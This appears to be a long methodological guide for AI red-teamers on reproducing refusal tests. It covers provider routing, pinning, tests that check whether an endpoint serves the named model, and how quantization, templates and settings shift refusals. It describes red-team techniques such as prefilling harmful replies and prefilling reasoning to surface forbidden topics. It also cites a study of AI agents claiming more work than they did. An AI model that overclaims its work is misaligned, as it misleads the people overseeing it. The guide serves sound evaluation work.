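Computers round after each step of arithmetic, so the order of the steps can affect the result. For example, if a machine that keeps three significant digits adds 4 to 1,000, it gets 1,004 and rounds to 1,000. Adding a second 4 gives 1,000 again. If the machine instead adds the two 4s first and then adds 8 to 1,000, it gets 1,008 and rounds to 1,010. Real hardware keeps more digits, but a language model does billions of these operations for every token.

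Providers save time by processing many customers' requests together in a batch. The size of the batch can change how the hardware splits up the sums, and so the order in which it adds the numbers. The effect on the scores is usually too small to matter, but if "Sorry" and "Never" have almost equal scores, it can change which word comes first and therefore the whole reply. The outcome depends partly on who else is using the service at that moment, which the tester can't control or look up afterwards (tianpan.co, *The Deterministic Seed Your Eval Suite Set That Your Provider Quietly Ignored*, 2026).

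Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, found that batch size, the number of GPUs (the chips that run the model) and the GPU version all changed replies under these conditions. The effect was largest in reasoning models, because a small difference early in a long chain of reasoning can change the rest of it. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) adds that the effect is stronger in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks, because a tiny change in a score can select a different sub-network.

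Software can prevent this by keeping the order of the arithmetic the same for every batch size. In a test that tianpan.co describes, this made all 1,000 replies identical, but the run took 42 seconds instead of 26. A provider that sells speed has little reason to accept that slowdown. Higton and colleagues' perfect results on their own machines show that repeatability is possible in a controlled set-up, but Yuan and colleagues' results suggest that someone with different GPUs may get different replies, however carefully they copy the settings.

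The temperature setting may also have no effect. In a June 2026 test for *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), OpenRouter accepted a request to GPT-5.5 with the temperature at 1.5 and returned a normal answer with no error, even though GPT-5.5, a closed model, doesn't support the setting. The setting did work on the open-weight models in that study, but a successful request doesn't prove that it worked. OpenRouter's "require_parameters" option, which is off by default, restricts a request to providers that support every parameter in it.

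Rounding will seldom change the answer to a question the model almost always refuses. It is more likely to change the answer to a borderline question, and those are the questions people argue about. A tester who assumes temperature zero makes repeats pointless and sends such a question only once might have gotten a different reply a minute later.

### What pinning fixes

On OpenRouter, a pinned request includes these settings:

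```json
"provider": {
  "order": ["deepinfra/turbo"],
  "allow_fallbacks": false,
  "require_parameters": true
}
```

On OpenRouter, the name "deepinfra" covers all of that company's endpoints for the model, while "deepinfra/turbo" selects one. If the tester lists two providers, OpenRouter can still switch from the first to the second. If the request is pinned to a single provider and that provider is down, the tester gets an error message, which is much better than a reply from somewhere else.

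*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), which tests whether AI agents claim to have done more work than they did, is a good example to follow. For each of two open-weight models on OpenRouter, the researchers pinned two providers in turn (Baidu and Novita for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Alibaba and Novita for Qwen3.8-27B). They ran each of five scenarios ten times per provider, for a total of 200 runs. They then checked the provider tag saved with each run, found that no run had switched providers, and published results for each provider as well as the combined figure. A finding is less likely to be one provider's mistake if both pinned providers give similar results, and publishing separate figures shows any disagreement that an average would hide.

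Pinning a provider doesn't stop its endpoint from changing. When Azure repaired its endpoint in August 2025, the name stayed the same, but a tester who had pinned it the week before would have got different results afterwards. The record should therefore include the date as well as the provider. Pinning also doesn't remove rounding differences.

The July 2026 forum post warned AI safety researchers about these problems. Its author said that around half of those he had spoken to didn't know providers could serve such different copies of the same model, and that bad endpoints had already undermined a published result about R1's reasoning. The post originally gave prominence to the claim that 31 of 32 influential AI safety codebases used OpenRouter unsafely. The AI model Claude had produced that count, along with an audit that found gaps in the disclosures of all ten providers it examined.

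One critic agreed that people should pin but called the research "slop". The count included MathArena, a mathematics benchmark, as an AI safety project. The audit also marked Anthropic down for giving no written guarantee that a dated model would stay fixed, but Anthropic's documentation says it doesn't update the weights or configuration of an existing model ID. The author moved the count to a footnote, described the projects as AI and AI safety codebases, and said he had only spot-checked the numbers. He also acknowledged the error about Anthropic, and the critic withdrew his downvote.

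The count is too weak to use as an estimate of how common the problem is. Even an accurate count would show only how many projects left the provider unspecified, and the author accepts that finding out whether this changed a project's results would take detailed knowledge of that project. The case for pinning the provider doesn't depend on the count, because Higton and colleagues and Artificial Analysis measured the differences between providers directly.

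### Other ways to choose an endpoint

Default routing is the right choice for a claim about what people get when they use OpenRouter normally. The tester should still save the provider's name with every reply. Without the names, if 9 of 10 replies are refusals, the tester can't tell whether all nine came from one provider. For a claim about the weights, or a comparison between two prompts, default routing adds variation that the tester doesn't control.

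A precision floor restricts the router to endpoints above a certain number of bits per weight. It excludes the most heavily compressed copies, but it doesn't fix old software, short output limits or a faulty parser (the code that turns the model's text into a tool call). Oliva, writing for OpenRouter, blames parsers more than quantization for bad tool calls, and reports that one provider's 4-bit copy beat other providers' 8-bit copies on science questions. These findings don't show that quantization leaves refusals unchanged. An 8-bit floor may also exclude endpoints that serve gpt-oss-120b as released, because OpenAI published most of the model's weights in a 4-bit format. Artificial Analysis uses that format for its reference deployment.

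A higher price does not guarantee higher precision. The forum post gives the example of Llama 3.3 70B, which Meta released at 16 bits per weight. The most expensive endpoint ran it at 8 bits, a cheaper one at 16, and the cheapest at 8.

Routing by tool-call quality began in October 2025, when *Provider Variance* (Clark, 2025) introduced Exacto, a selection of endpoints with better records on tool calls. Since March 2026, an automatic version has applied by default to requests with tools. This version moves providers with unusually poor speed, tool calls or benchmark scores to the back of the queue, and users can add ":exacto" to a model's name to use it for other requests. In Oliva's first results, the share of faulty tool calls fell from 5.6% to 3.5% for gpt-oss-120b, and DeepSeek V3.2's score on a simulated airline help desk rose from 69% to 74%.

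That helps someone building an agent, but it's of limited use for studying refusals. According to OpenRouter's *Auto Exacto*, the error rate counts only requests in which the model finished by making a tool call. It therefore leaves out refusals made without a tool call, and it counts a well-formed call that does something harmful as a success. The system can also change providers in the middle of a conversation when another provider's results improve, so a red-teamer testing an agent should pin the endpoint.

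Testers have the most control when they rent GPUs by the hour, because they can choose the exact file and software, leave out filters and publish the whole set-up for others to repeat. This is the best basis for a claim about the weights, although it can't show what a provider's customers receive, and testers can still make mistakes in the set-up. Cost is the main obstacle for volunteers. Artificial Analysis uses between four and sixteen data-centre GPUs for each of its reference deployments, and rented machines are billed even while they sit idle between prompts. Volunteers can spend less by exploring on a pinned endpoint and renting hardware only to confirm findings that people are likely to dispute.

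## Checking that an endpoint serves the model it names

Pinning determines which provider answers, but the tester still has to trust that provider about what it is running. A provider could substitute a smaller model, an older version or a heavily compressed copy, and outsiders can't inspect its machines. In April 2026 the operator of Glama, a service that connects users to many models, wrote on Hacker News that the service had dropped all its third-party providers because some were "obviously lying about their quantization".

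A tester can check which model an endpoint serves by comparing its replies with those of a trusted copy. The copy can be a reference deployment or, if the endpoint belongs to a reseller, the developer's own service. Asking the model its name doesn't help, because a system prompt can supply the answer.

### Comparing two samples of replies

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats this as the standard statistical problem of deciding whether two samples come from the same distribution. The tester sends the same prompts many times, with the same settings, to the endpoint and to the reference. If both run the same model in the same way, the two sets of replies should differ only by chance.

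Looking for exact matches is little use, since two long replies are almost never identical even when one model wrote both. Gao and colleagues instead line up two replies to the same prompt and count the positions where they have the same character. Their test statistic estimates a distance called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD = R + E − 2C

R is the average count for two replies from the reference, E for two from the endpoint, and C for one from each. If the endpoint matches the reference, the three averages should be about equal and the MMD close to zero. Suppose R is 12, E is 14 and C is 10. The MMD is then 6, because replies from the same source resemble each other more than they resemble replies from the other source.

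To find out whether 6 is large, the tester can pool all the replies, split them at random into two groups and recalculate the MMD, perhaps a thousand times. The p-value is the share of these random splits that give an MMD at least as large as the original. The tester chooses a false-alarm rate in advance, the probability of flagging an endpoint that matches the reference. An endpoint fails if its p-value is below that rate.

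In simulations with 25 prompts, ten replies to each and a 5% false-alarm rate, the test detected compressed or watermarked copies about 77% of the time. Watermarks are hidden patterns that let a provider recognise its own text later. The test also detected light further training more than half the time, even when the training used computer code and the prompts came from Wikipedia. It was poor at distinguishing 16-bit from 32-bit arithmetic, so Gao and colleagues passed any endpoint that matched either in their audit of real providers.

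That audit covered 31 endpoints for four Llama models at nine providers in the summer of 2024, and each check cost less than a dollar. Eleven endpoints failed, including all four of Perplexity's. At the 1% false-alarm rate used, chance alone would have produced fewer than one failure. One of Perplexity's endpoints differed from Meta's weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo does. This doesn't show that Perplexity had swapped the model, because the endpoint's replies were less varied than the reference's, and a lower temperature could also cause that. All of Together's endpoints passed. Liang co-founded Together, though Gao and colleagues state that no provider saw the results before publication.

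### Tests that need only one word

Several methods from 2026 use much shorter replies and rely on language models being bad at choosing at random. Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, asked 165 models on OpenRouter questions such as "name a random number between 1 and 100". Qwen3-Max answered 42 all 30 times, and Claude Sonnet 5 favoured 47.

Bruckner's full set has ten tasks, including naming a city and flipping a coin, in each of four languages. The tester turns reasoning off, sets the temperature to 1, repeats each question about 15 times and measures how far the endpoint's answer frequencies are from the reference's. The distance runs from 0 for identical frequencies to 1 for no answers in common. With all 40 questions, or about 600 requests, there is a cut-off at which 7.3% of genuine copies fail and 7.3% of different models pass. With eight questions and about 120 requests, both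 error rates rise to 10.6%.

Those figures come from comparing one half of a model's answers with the other half. When one provider is checked against another, the chance that a genuine copy looks closer to the reference than a different model does falls from 97% to 88%. The method also doesn't work on models that always reason before answering.

*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a similar test for resellers. The tester sends five questions, each with a fixed list of options, 50 times each (250 requests in total), and compares the answers with 1,000 stored answers per question from the reference. An audit costs between 0.3 and 4.8 cents, depending on the model.

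Miao and colleagues tested 16 models, substituting each one for every other. For the four advertised models they examined most closely, the test was correct more than 99.5% of the time. But fifteen of every sixteen comparisons were substitutions, so this average is a poor measure of how often the test wrongly flags the advertised model as a substitute. It also doesn't measure how well the test detects a compressed copy of the advertised model, because every substitute was a different model.

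### A worked example

Suppose a tester asks the reference and an endpoint to "choose one: blue, green or red", 100 times each. These counts are invented.

| | Blue | Green | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 70 | 20 | 10 |
| Endpoint | 52 | 30 | 18 |
| Expected from each if they are the same | 61 | 25 | 14 |

The expected counts are the averages of the two rows above. Miao and colleagues measure the mismatch with Pearson's chi-squared statistic:

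χ² = the sum of (observed − expected)² ÷ expected, over all six observed counts

Each row's blue count is 9 away from 61, which adds 9² ÷ 61 = 1.33 per row. Green adds 1.00 per row and red adds 1.14, so the total for the two rows is 2 × (1.33 + 1.00 + 1.14) = 6.94. With three options, a value above 5.99 should occur by chance 5% of the time, and a value above 9.21 should occur 1% of the time. The p-value for 6.94 is 0.031.

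The p-value means that two identical endpoints would differ at least this much about 3% of the time, not that there is a 97% chance the provider is cheating. The endpoint therefore fails at a 5% false-alarm rate and passes at 1%, so the tester should choose the rate before seeing the counts.

The full test has five questions, and a tester who accused a provider whenever any one of them looked odd would raise too many false alarms. Miao and colleagues combine the five p-values like this:

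T = the average of tan(π × (½ − p))

combined p = ½ − arctan(T) ÷ π

If the other four questions gave p-values of 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, T would be about 1.9 and the combined p-value about 0.15, so the tester would have no grounds for a complaint. But the formula gives very small p-values a lot of weight. If the colour question had given 0.0001, the combined value would have been about 0.0005, however ordinary the other four answers were.

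### Watching which tool the model picks

*AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) fingerprints a model by how often it picks each of several tools that do the same job under different names. The tester gives the model these tools and a simple task, such as scheduling a meeting, and shuffles the tools' order each time so that a tendency to pick the first one listed doesn't distort the result.

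An audit with 20 tasks and 50 attempts at each takes 1,000 requests and costs under a dollar. When tested on 36 small open-weight models, each with at most 14 billion parameters, it distinguished all 630 pairs, and no model failed when compared with itself. With half as many requests, it still distinguished 99.84% of the pairs.

The test is much less useful for detecting compression. Wang and colleagues tried it on two 8-bit copies and two 4-bit copies, and it flagged only one of the 4-bit copies. Model equality testing flagged both 4-bit copies but neither 8-bit copy.

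### How an honest provider can fail

Wang and colleagues also tested what happens when a provider adds a system prompt that the tester doesn't know about. They gave five small models a system prompt that was a single space, "You are a helpful assistant" or a customer-service prompt of about 50 tokens. The weights never changed, so it would have been wrong to conclude that the provider had swapped the model.

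Model equality testing flagged 10 of the 15 combinations. The single space was enough for three of the five models. The method in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, which scores an endpoint's replies against those of a locally run copy, flagged eight combinations, and the tool-choice test flagged one.

The text-based tests worked as designed, since the system prompts had changed the replies. It would be a mistake to conclude from different replies alone that the endpoint served a different model. A red-teamer may be glad to learn about a hidden system prompt, but it isn't evidence of fraud.

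A tester can look for an added system prompt by comparing the number of input tokens the API reports with a local count of the same message, made using the official chat template. Wang and colleagues did this for 75 endpoints on OpenRouter and found that 44% departed from the template in some way. Only nine showed a constant surplus, and for five of those it was a single token, which could easily be a formatting difference. The largest surplus, on an endpoint for Llama 3.2 3B, was 25 tokens, which is enough for a short system prompt.

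They then ran the tests on nine OpenRouter endpoints. Model equality testing flagged eight and the tool-choice test flagged two. Nobody outside the providers knows which verdicts were right. Two testers using different tests could therefore post opposite conclusions about most of these endpoints, even if both ran their tests correctly.

Changing the settings can cause the same problem. Miao and colleagues made 26 such changes to endpoints that were still running the advertised model. When a system prompt asked for direct answers, lower-case answers, even-handed choices or a particular data format, DeepSeek's model passed the test at most 1% of the time. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed at least 69% of the time after minor changes, but some minor changes made the other three models fail often.

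Sensitive tests find differences between almost all providers of the same model, even without deliberate changes. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026) could distinguish the two providers in 14 of 15 pairs serving one open-weight model. They attribute this to quantization and to differences in the code that does the arithmetic. Bruckner compared 34 pairs of providers that listed the same model, and ten pairs differed more than the most similar 5% of pairs of different models. He lists updated weights, permitted quantization and caching as possible innocent causes.

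Surveys of many endpoints can produce many false alarms. If 5 of 100 endpoints serve the wrong model and a test with a 5% false-alarm rate catches all five, it will also flag about 5 of the other 95, so about half the accusations will be false. Repeating the test with fresh samples and a lower false-alarm rate will remove most of the errors caused by chance, but a provider that serves the named model with a hidden system prompt will fail again.

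*KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) avoids some of these problems by asking about obscure facts with numerical answers. It uses questions that the reference model answers consistently, even if wrongly, and that other models tend to answer differently. Across six configurations with different prompts and settings, the method caught all 60 substitutions and raised no false alarms in 30 trials without a substitution. It flagged 7 of 28 endpoints at real resellers. Because the method ignores changes in configuration, it can't detect them, and passing the test means only that the model is probably the right one.

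A tester who gets a failing result should publish the settings, date, reference and p-value, and say that the endpoint's answers differed from the reference's. Claiming that the provider swapped the model requires more evidence, such as answers that closely match a particular cheaper model's, or an admission by the provider.

### When only some requests go to another model

A reseller can save money with less risk by sending only some requests to a cheaper model. If the share is s, the endpoint's answers follow a mixture:

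endpoint = (1 − s) × advertised model + s × substitute

Suppose the advertised model picks blue 70% of the time and the substitute 20%. If a tenth of requests go to the substitute, the endpoint picks blue 65% of the time. That is 5 points below the advertised model, compared with 50 if every request went to the substitute. Detecting a gap a tenth of the size takes roughly a hundred times as many requests.

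Detecting a substitute model is easier if it gives answers that the advertised model never gives. Suppose half of the substitute's answers are "purple". If a tenth of requests are diverted to it, 5% of all answers will be "purple", and 60 requests have a 95% chance of producing at least one. Halving the diverted share only doubles the number of requests needed.

Zhang and colleagues look for such giveaways in random digits and strings. They simulated resellers by mixing real replies from 17 models. When 30% of requests went to a substitute, their method detected it 85% of the time on average using 80 requests, with a false-alarm rate of 1.7%. This average excludes 54 of the 272 pairs of models because they were too hard to tell apart. Many of those pairs were closely related models, which is a serious gap because a cheaper model from the same family is an obvious substitute.

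Sending more requests won't help if the reseller recognises the test questions and sends them to the genuine model, which is easy when the questions are published. Wang and colleagues trained a small model to imitate a larger one's tool choices on 48 tasks. The small model passed on those tasks but failed on 12 new ones, so it's worth keeping some questions private.

### Moonshot's checks on Kimi providers

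Developers can run larger comparisons than volunteers can, and they have a reason to, since users may blame the model for a provider's faults. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the open-weight Kimi models, publishes a tool for checking providers. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* sends 4,000 requests to each provider and compares the results with those from the company's official API. It measures whether the endpoint calls a tool on the same requests as the official API:

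F1 = 2 × requests on which both call a tool ÷ (the endpoint's calls + the official API's calls)

It also measures how many of the endpoint's calls are in the required format. Repeated runs of the official API on Kimi K2 0905 agreed with each other about 84% of the time by the F1 measure, so Moonshot set the pass mark at 80%. These are some of the results from November 15, 2025:

| Who ran Kimi K2 0905 | F1 | Calls in the right format |
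|---|---|---|
| Moonshot's official API | the reference | 100% |
| Fireworks | 80% or more | 100% |
| Together | 80% or more | 72% |
| vLLM, run as a comparison | 80% or more | 76% |
| Groq | 70% | 100% |
| Nebius | 51% | 84% |

A provider can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Groq formatted all its tool calls correctly, but it often made them on different requests than the official API did. Nebius called a tool only 644 times, while the official API did so 1,274 times. On another model, Kimi K2 Thinking, Chutes made more calls than the official API, 3,657 against 1,958.

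At Together and three other providers, 72% or 73% of calls were in the right format. The serving programs vLLM and SGLang scored 76% and 73%. Moonshot advises providers to add software that forces each call into the required format. If the four providers hadn't added it, that would explain their similar scores better than all four having swapped the model.

In vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, a developer describes trying to match Moonshot's results. The first attempt used the published weights for Kimi K2 0905 but performed so badly that the developer called it "broken". If a commercial provider had produced the same results, forum users could easily have accused it of fraud.

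Moonshot replaced this tool with a broader one in April 2026. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* reports that wrong temperature and top_p settings caused many of the poor benchmark scores that users had reported. The company's own API now enforces fixed values for both in thinking mode. The new tool checks the settings first, then tests image reading, long mathematical reasoning, tool calls and programming. A full run took about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each, which is too much for most volunteers. They can still run the older tool-call test, because Moonshot has published half of the test's 4,000 requests.

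Moonshot competes with the providers it grades by selling its own access to Kimi, and it uses its own API as the standard, so independent repeats of its tests would be valuable. Its documentation can also show that a suspected provider has done nothing wrong. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.6* model card, Moonshot releases that model in a 4-bit format, so a provider that serves it at 4 bits isn't using lower precision than the official release.

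### The right model can still refuse differently

Like Artificial Analysis's accuracy index, most of these tests use harmless questions, so they can miss a filter or selective rerouting. Some methods ignore safety behaviour on purpose. Bruckner leaves refusals out of the fingerprint so that changes to a provider's safety measures won't affect the result. Wang and colleagues added a system prompt telling six models to be helpful, harmless and honest, and the tool-choice test flagged none of them. That is the correct result for an identity test, but the same prompt could change how often a model refuses. None of the checks Moonshot lists for its new tool measures refusals.

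A red-teamer should therefore also compare the endpoint and the reference on the prompts in dispute. Gao and colleagues note that a tester can replace the character count with any feature of the reply, and the natural feature here is whether the model refused. If the reference refuses the question about household cleaners in 9 of 50 new conversations and the endpoint refuses it in 21 of 50, the expected count is 15 refusals each, χ² is 6.9, and the p-value is about 0.009. If the endpoint has also passed an identity test, a system prompt or a filter is a more likely explanation for the difference than a different model.

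## Running the model on your own machine

Someone who runs a model on their own machine knows which model answered. No router can switch endpoints, and no other customers' requests share the batch. A local run can give exactly the same answers again if the model file, software and hardware stay the same. In *Broken on Arrival*, Patodiya (2026) regenerated 225 answers on a second machine with the same type of graphics card and the same version of Ollama, and every answer matched byte for byte.

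It's much harder for a stranger to match the model file, chat template and settings. Tester B, who was refused 2 times out of 10 when asking about household cleaners, used a 4-bit file in llama.cpp. Someone checking B's result may download a different person's conversion of the model, open it in a runner that applies another chat template, and leave settings at defaults that B had changed, all without seeing any difference in the chat window.

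### The file and who made it

Developers usually publish weights at 16 bits. Before llama.cpp can use them, someone has to convert them to its file format, GGUF, and most people then want a quantized version. The developer, the operators of a library such as Ollama's, or a volunteer on Hugging Face may do this, and each may use a different method.

The name on a download page doesn't reliably identify the model file. Patodiya found that a Phi-3.5-mini file in Ollama's library was byte-for-byte identical to files in two Hugging Face uploads with unrelated names. A third upload had the same weights. Two testers who ran the same file under different names could easily think they had confirmed a result on independent copies.

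Some public files barely work. In August 2026 Patodiya tested 305 files from Ollama's official library, all but 14 of them quantized, and 22 popular files from Hugging Face. The Ollama files covered every build, across 15 model lines, that could write code, stated its precision and took up no more than 8 gigabytes. Each file got 15 easy programming tasks. An official file went on to a full set of 164 tasks if it solved at most two of the 15 while higher-precision versions of the same model solved eight or more.

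Seven official files, or 2.3%, failed. Six solved none of the 164 tasks, and the seventh solved six. Four of the seven were versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, two of Llama 3.2 1B and one of Phi-3.5-mini. All seven were 2-bit or 3-bit files of models with at most four billion parameters. There were only 48 such files, so about 15% of them failed.

The broken files produced text at normal speed, without crashing or refusing. One answered a request for a simple function with a fluent introduction, the function's first line and a description of it, but no working code. A crude scoring rule may count garbled text as compliance because it contains no refusal, and the tester may then wrongly report that quantization removed the model's safeguards.

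To find the cause, Patodiya rebuilt five of the seven files from the original weights. The rebuilt weights matched the published ones exactly, so nothing had corrupted the files. The trouble was that their makers had quantized the models without calibration. Calibration means running sample text through the model to see which weights affect its output most, then choosing the scales to keep the errors in those weights small. It made a large difference to Qwen2.5-Coder-3B:

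| File | Tasks solved as published (of 164) | Tasks solved with calibration |
|---|---|---|
| q2_K | 0 | 106–113 |
| q3_K_S | 0 | 13–30 |
| q3_K_M | 0 | 76–89 |
| q3_K_L | 0 | 80–86 |

The library's 4-bit file of the same model solved 132 without calibration. Phi-3.5-mini gained less, from 21 to 37 tasks in a like-for-like comparison. Patodiya didn't rebuild the two Llama files, and another uploader's calibrated versions also failed, so the cause of those failures is unknown. The uncalibrated recipe that ruined the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model left the 1.5-billion-parameter one working, so nobody can tell from the recipe alone whether a file will work.

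The first version of the study wrongly reported that the library's conversions were defective. It had compared the broken files with working files from another uploader, who had used calibration, so the two sets of files differed in calibration as well as in the converter. Forum users who compare two downloads can make the same mistake.

The count of seven is a minimum, because the test could identify a bad file only when a better version of the same model worked. Every file of DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B did badly, including the unquantized one, so none of them was included in the count. The library was still offering the five files that Patodiya rebuilt in October, with no warning on their pages.

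### How many bits a file really uses

The "4" in Q4_K_M, a popular llama.cpp format, is a nominal number of bits per weight. The actual average is usually higher because quantized files keep some parts of the model at higher precision. In *QuantiBias*, Ferrara (2026) measured two "3-bit" files at 4.0 and 4.3 bits per weight. The gap can be larger in tiny models. Patodiya found that the 2-bit and 3-bit files of Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B used 5.4 to 5.9 bits per weight, because the model's dimensions don't fit the low-bit format and the software falls back to a larger one.

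Anyone can estimate the true figure:

bits per weight = 8 × file size in bytes ÷ number of parameters

A 5-gigabyte file of an 8-billion-parameter model therefore holds about 5 bits per weight, whatever its name.

### Why the average can hold while answers change

Rounding can change a reply when two words are nearly tied. Suppose a model opens with "Sorry" if three weights add up to more than zero and with "Never" if they add up to less. (A real model combines billions of weights, but the principle is the same.)

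| Version | The three weights | Total | First word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.24, −0.17, −0.06 | +0.01 | Sorry |
| 4 bits, scale 0.10 | 0.20, −0.20, −0.10 | −0.10 | Never |
| 4 bits, scale 0.13 | 0.26, −0.13, 0.00 | +0.13 | Sorry |
| 8 bits, scale 0.00625 | 0.2375, −0.16875, −0.0625 | +0.00625 | Sorry |

Although both versions are 4-bit, only one changes the word, because they use different scales and so round the weights to different values. If the original total had been 0.5, neither would have changed the word.

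Quantization can tip near-ties either way, so a benchmark average may hardly change. In *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026) counted the changes in a 27-billion-parameter model that picks answers from a fixed list. Quantized to Q4_K_M, the model gave only six fewer correct answers out of 31,275, but about 1,000 answers changed, including 436 that became wrong and 430 that became right. Someone looking for questions that only the original gets right would therefore find hundreds.

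### What quantization does to refusals

Individual refusals can also change while the overall rate stays the same. In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, Kaya (2026) compared quantized copies of three small models with the originals. In one test, Kaya prefilled the start of a compliant reply to each harmful request. At 8 bits, the judge model's verdict changed on 3% to 10% of requests, but the share of harmful replies moved by at most 1.2 percentage points, which could easily be chance.

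At 4 bits, two of the three models shifted, in opposite directions. Llama 3.2 3B complied with 34.8% of jailbreak prompts, down from 45.0%. It also seemed to refuse more harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, so it wasn't clearly better at recognising harm. Qwen2.5 3B, when given the start of a harmful reply, continued it 24.2% of the time, up from 18.0%. Kaya also read a sample and estimated that increase at 19 points, with an uncertainty range of 6 to 33.

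Kaya then tested whether any disturbance of that size would have the same effect, by shuffling the real rounding errors among nearby weights in some copies and using random noise of equal size in others. On average, these copies hardly shifted. When Kaya reversed the sign of every real error, the estimated shift also reversed, and when Kaya doubled the errors, it grew. The direction of the shift therefore came from the particular errors in that file. llama.cpp's Q4_K_M format, which makes different errors, shifted neither model, so two people can both run "Llama 3.2 3B at 4 bits" and correctly report different refusal rates.

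A larger comparison also suggests that Q4_K_M has a fairly small effect on refusals. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested 51 combinations of model and format. Q4_K_M changed the refusal rate by less than 3 points in all six models, according to the judge model. Two other 4-bit methods, AWQ and GPTQ, changed it by as much as 57 points. In seven of the 11 AWQ and GPTQ builds, refusals of harmful requests fell by at least 12 points while measures of text quality held steady or improved, so a user who checked only the quality of the model's writing would have missed the drop.

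Knowing the quantization method isn't enough to predict how it will affect refusals. Kadadekar's AWQ build of Llama 3.2 3B had a refusal rate 23 points lower than the original model's, while Kaya's showed no clear change. The two studies used different prompts, and their builds may also have differed.

Some of the safety loss reported in quantized models comes from the scoring method. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) tested eight models with fewer than two billion parameters. A search for refusal phrases found that refusals fell by 4.7 points at 4-bit quantization. After correction against the judgements of two human annotators, harmful compliance rose by only 2.6 points. Small models often give replies that neither refuse nor help, which a phrase search counts as compliance.

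The damage is much clearer below 3 bits per weight. Ferrara asked models to continue articles that opened with a stereotype and counted how often they challenged it or declined. Down to 4 bits, this share stayed within 5 points of the original model's. At 2.8 bits and below, it fell by 25 to 54 points. The most compressed ordinary copy of Qwen3.6-27B often didn't continue the article, and 53% of its answers merely repeated the opening. These failures to write aren't evidence that the model now agreed with the stereotype.

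### What it does to reasoning

A quantized model can also reason differently while getting about as many answers right. In *Silent Failures in Quantized LLM Reasoning*, Oladri, Priya and Wu (2026) had a judge model classify 30,000 worked answers from five models. Accuracy never fell by more than 3.1 points. But among Llama 3.2 3B's wrong answers, the share that skipped necessary steps rose from 44% to 78% when the model was quantized to 4 bits.

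The study attributes such shifts to 4-bit quantization in two models, Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B, but its figures support this only for Llama 3.2 3B. Llama 3.1 8B gave correct answers with incomplete reasoning 29.9% of the time at 32 bits, 13.8% at 16 and 13.6% at 4, so nearly all of the drop occurred between 32 and 16 bits. The study also lists Qwen2.5-7B as unaffected, although its rate fell from 15.9% to 10.6%, which looks too large a drop to be chance with about 2,000 answers at each precision. A second judge model agreed with the first on only 71% of a sample.

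Stronger compression tends to make a model's reasoning longer and less accurate. In *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026), 4-bit weights largely preserved accuracy and reasoning length, but 3-bit weights lowered accuracy and lengthened reasoning, especially in smaller models. A limit on reply length that suits the original model may therefore cut off a 3-bit copy before it answers.

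### The "uncensored" R1 that refused again

In 2025 the AI search company Perplexity released R1-1776, a version of DeepSeek's R1 further trained to remove the political censorship described earlier. Outside tests gave conflicting results. *R1dacted* (2025) found no censored replies from R1-1776 in its set of questions. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) found that a 70-billion-parameter version refused topics sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party only when it was quantized.

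The method searches for topics instead of starting from a fixed list. It prefills the model's reasoning with the beginning of a list of forbidden topics and lets the model continue. It then has the model write six requests about each topic and counts the topic as refused if the model refuses at least half of them. Every refused topic becomes a starting point for finding more. R1-1776 refused none of the politically censored topics at 16 bits but refused ten groups of them at 8 bits. Perplexity's API had been serving the quantized version, and the company had fixed this by April 8, 2025.

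People who called R1-1776 uncensored and people who said it still refused could therefore both have been right, depending on the precision and the date. The result is surprising because 8-bit copies usually stay close to the original, as they did in Kaya's tests. Perhaps the extra training only just suppressed the refusals, so small rounding errors brought some back, but nobody has shown this. Although the finding covers only one model and one quantization method, it's a good reason to check an altered model at the precision people will use.

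### The chat template

A GGUF file normally contains the model's chat template, but two of Patodiya's 22 Hugging Face files, both of DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B, had none. Ollama used a generic template instead, and in 28 of 30 answers the model continued into invented turns of conversation. When Patodiya supplied the developer's documented format, with the same weights, the number of tasks solved rose from 16 to 98 for one file and from 18 to 101 for the other.

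One extra marker in the prompt can lower a model's score. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) applied the correct templates themselves and set Ollama to pass the text on unchanged, but Ollama still added a start-of-text marker. Removing it raised Llama 3.1 8B's score on a set of maths problems by 8 points. Models learn when to refuse from correctly formatted conversations, so formatting errors could plausibly affect refusals too, but neither of these tests measured refusals.

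### Settings the runner chooses for you

Temperature is the best-known default setting, and the repetition penalty is easier to overlook. The penalty lowers the score of any token that has already appeared, which discourages loops but hinders reasoning that must reuse the same numbers and words. Ollama applied a penalty of 1.1 by default in the version Pape and colleagues tested. Turning it off raised the maths score of a small DeepSeek R1 distillation by 11.7 points.

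Context length is the amount of text the runner lets the model handle at once, and runners often set it below the model's maximum to save memory. When a conversation grows too long, the runner may drop early messages or stop. A jailbreak that depends on something said twenty messages ago may work on one machine and fail on another only because their context lengths differ.

The prompt may set the model's reasoning effort. For gpt-oss, a line in the system prompt does this, so a tester who writes the prompt by hand and leaves out that line may be running the model at a different effort level from other testers.

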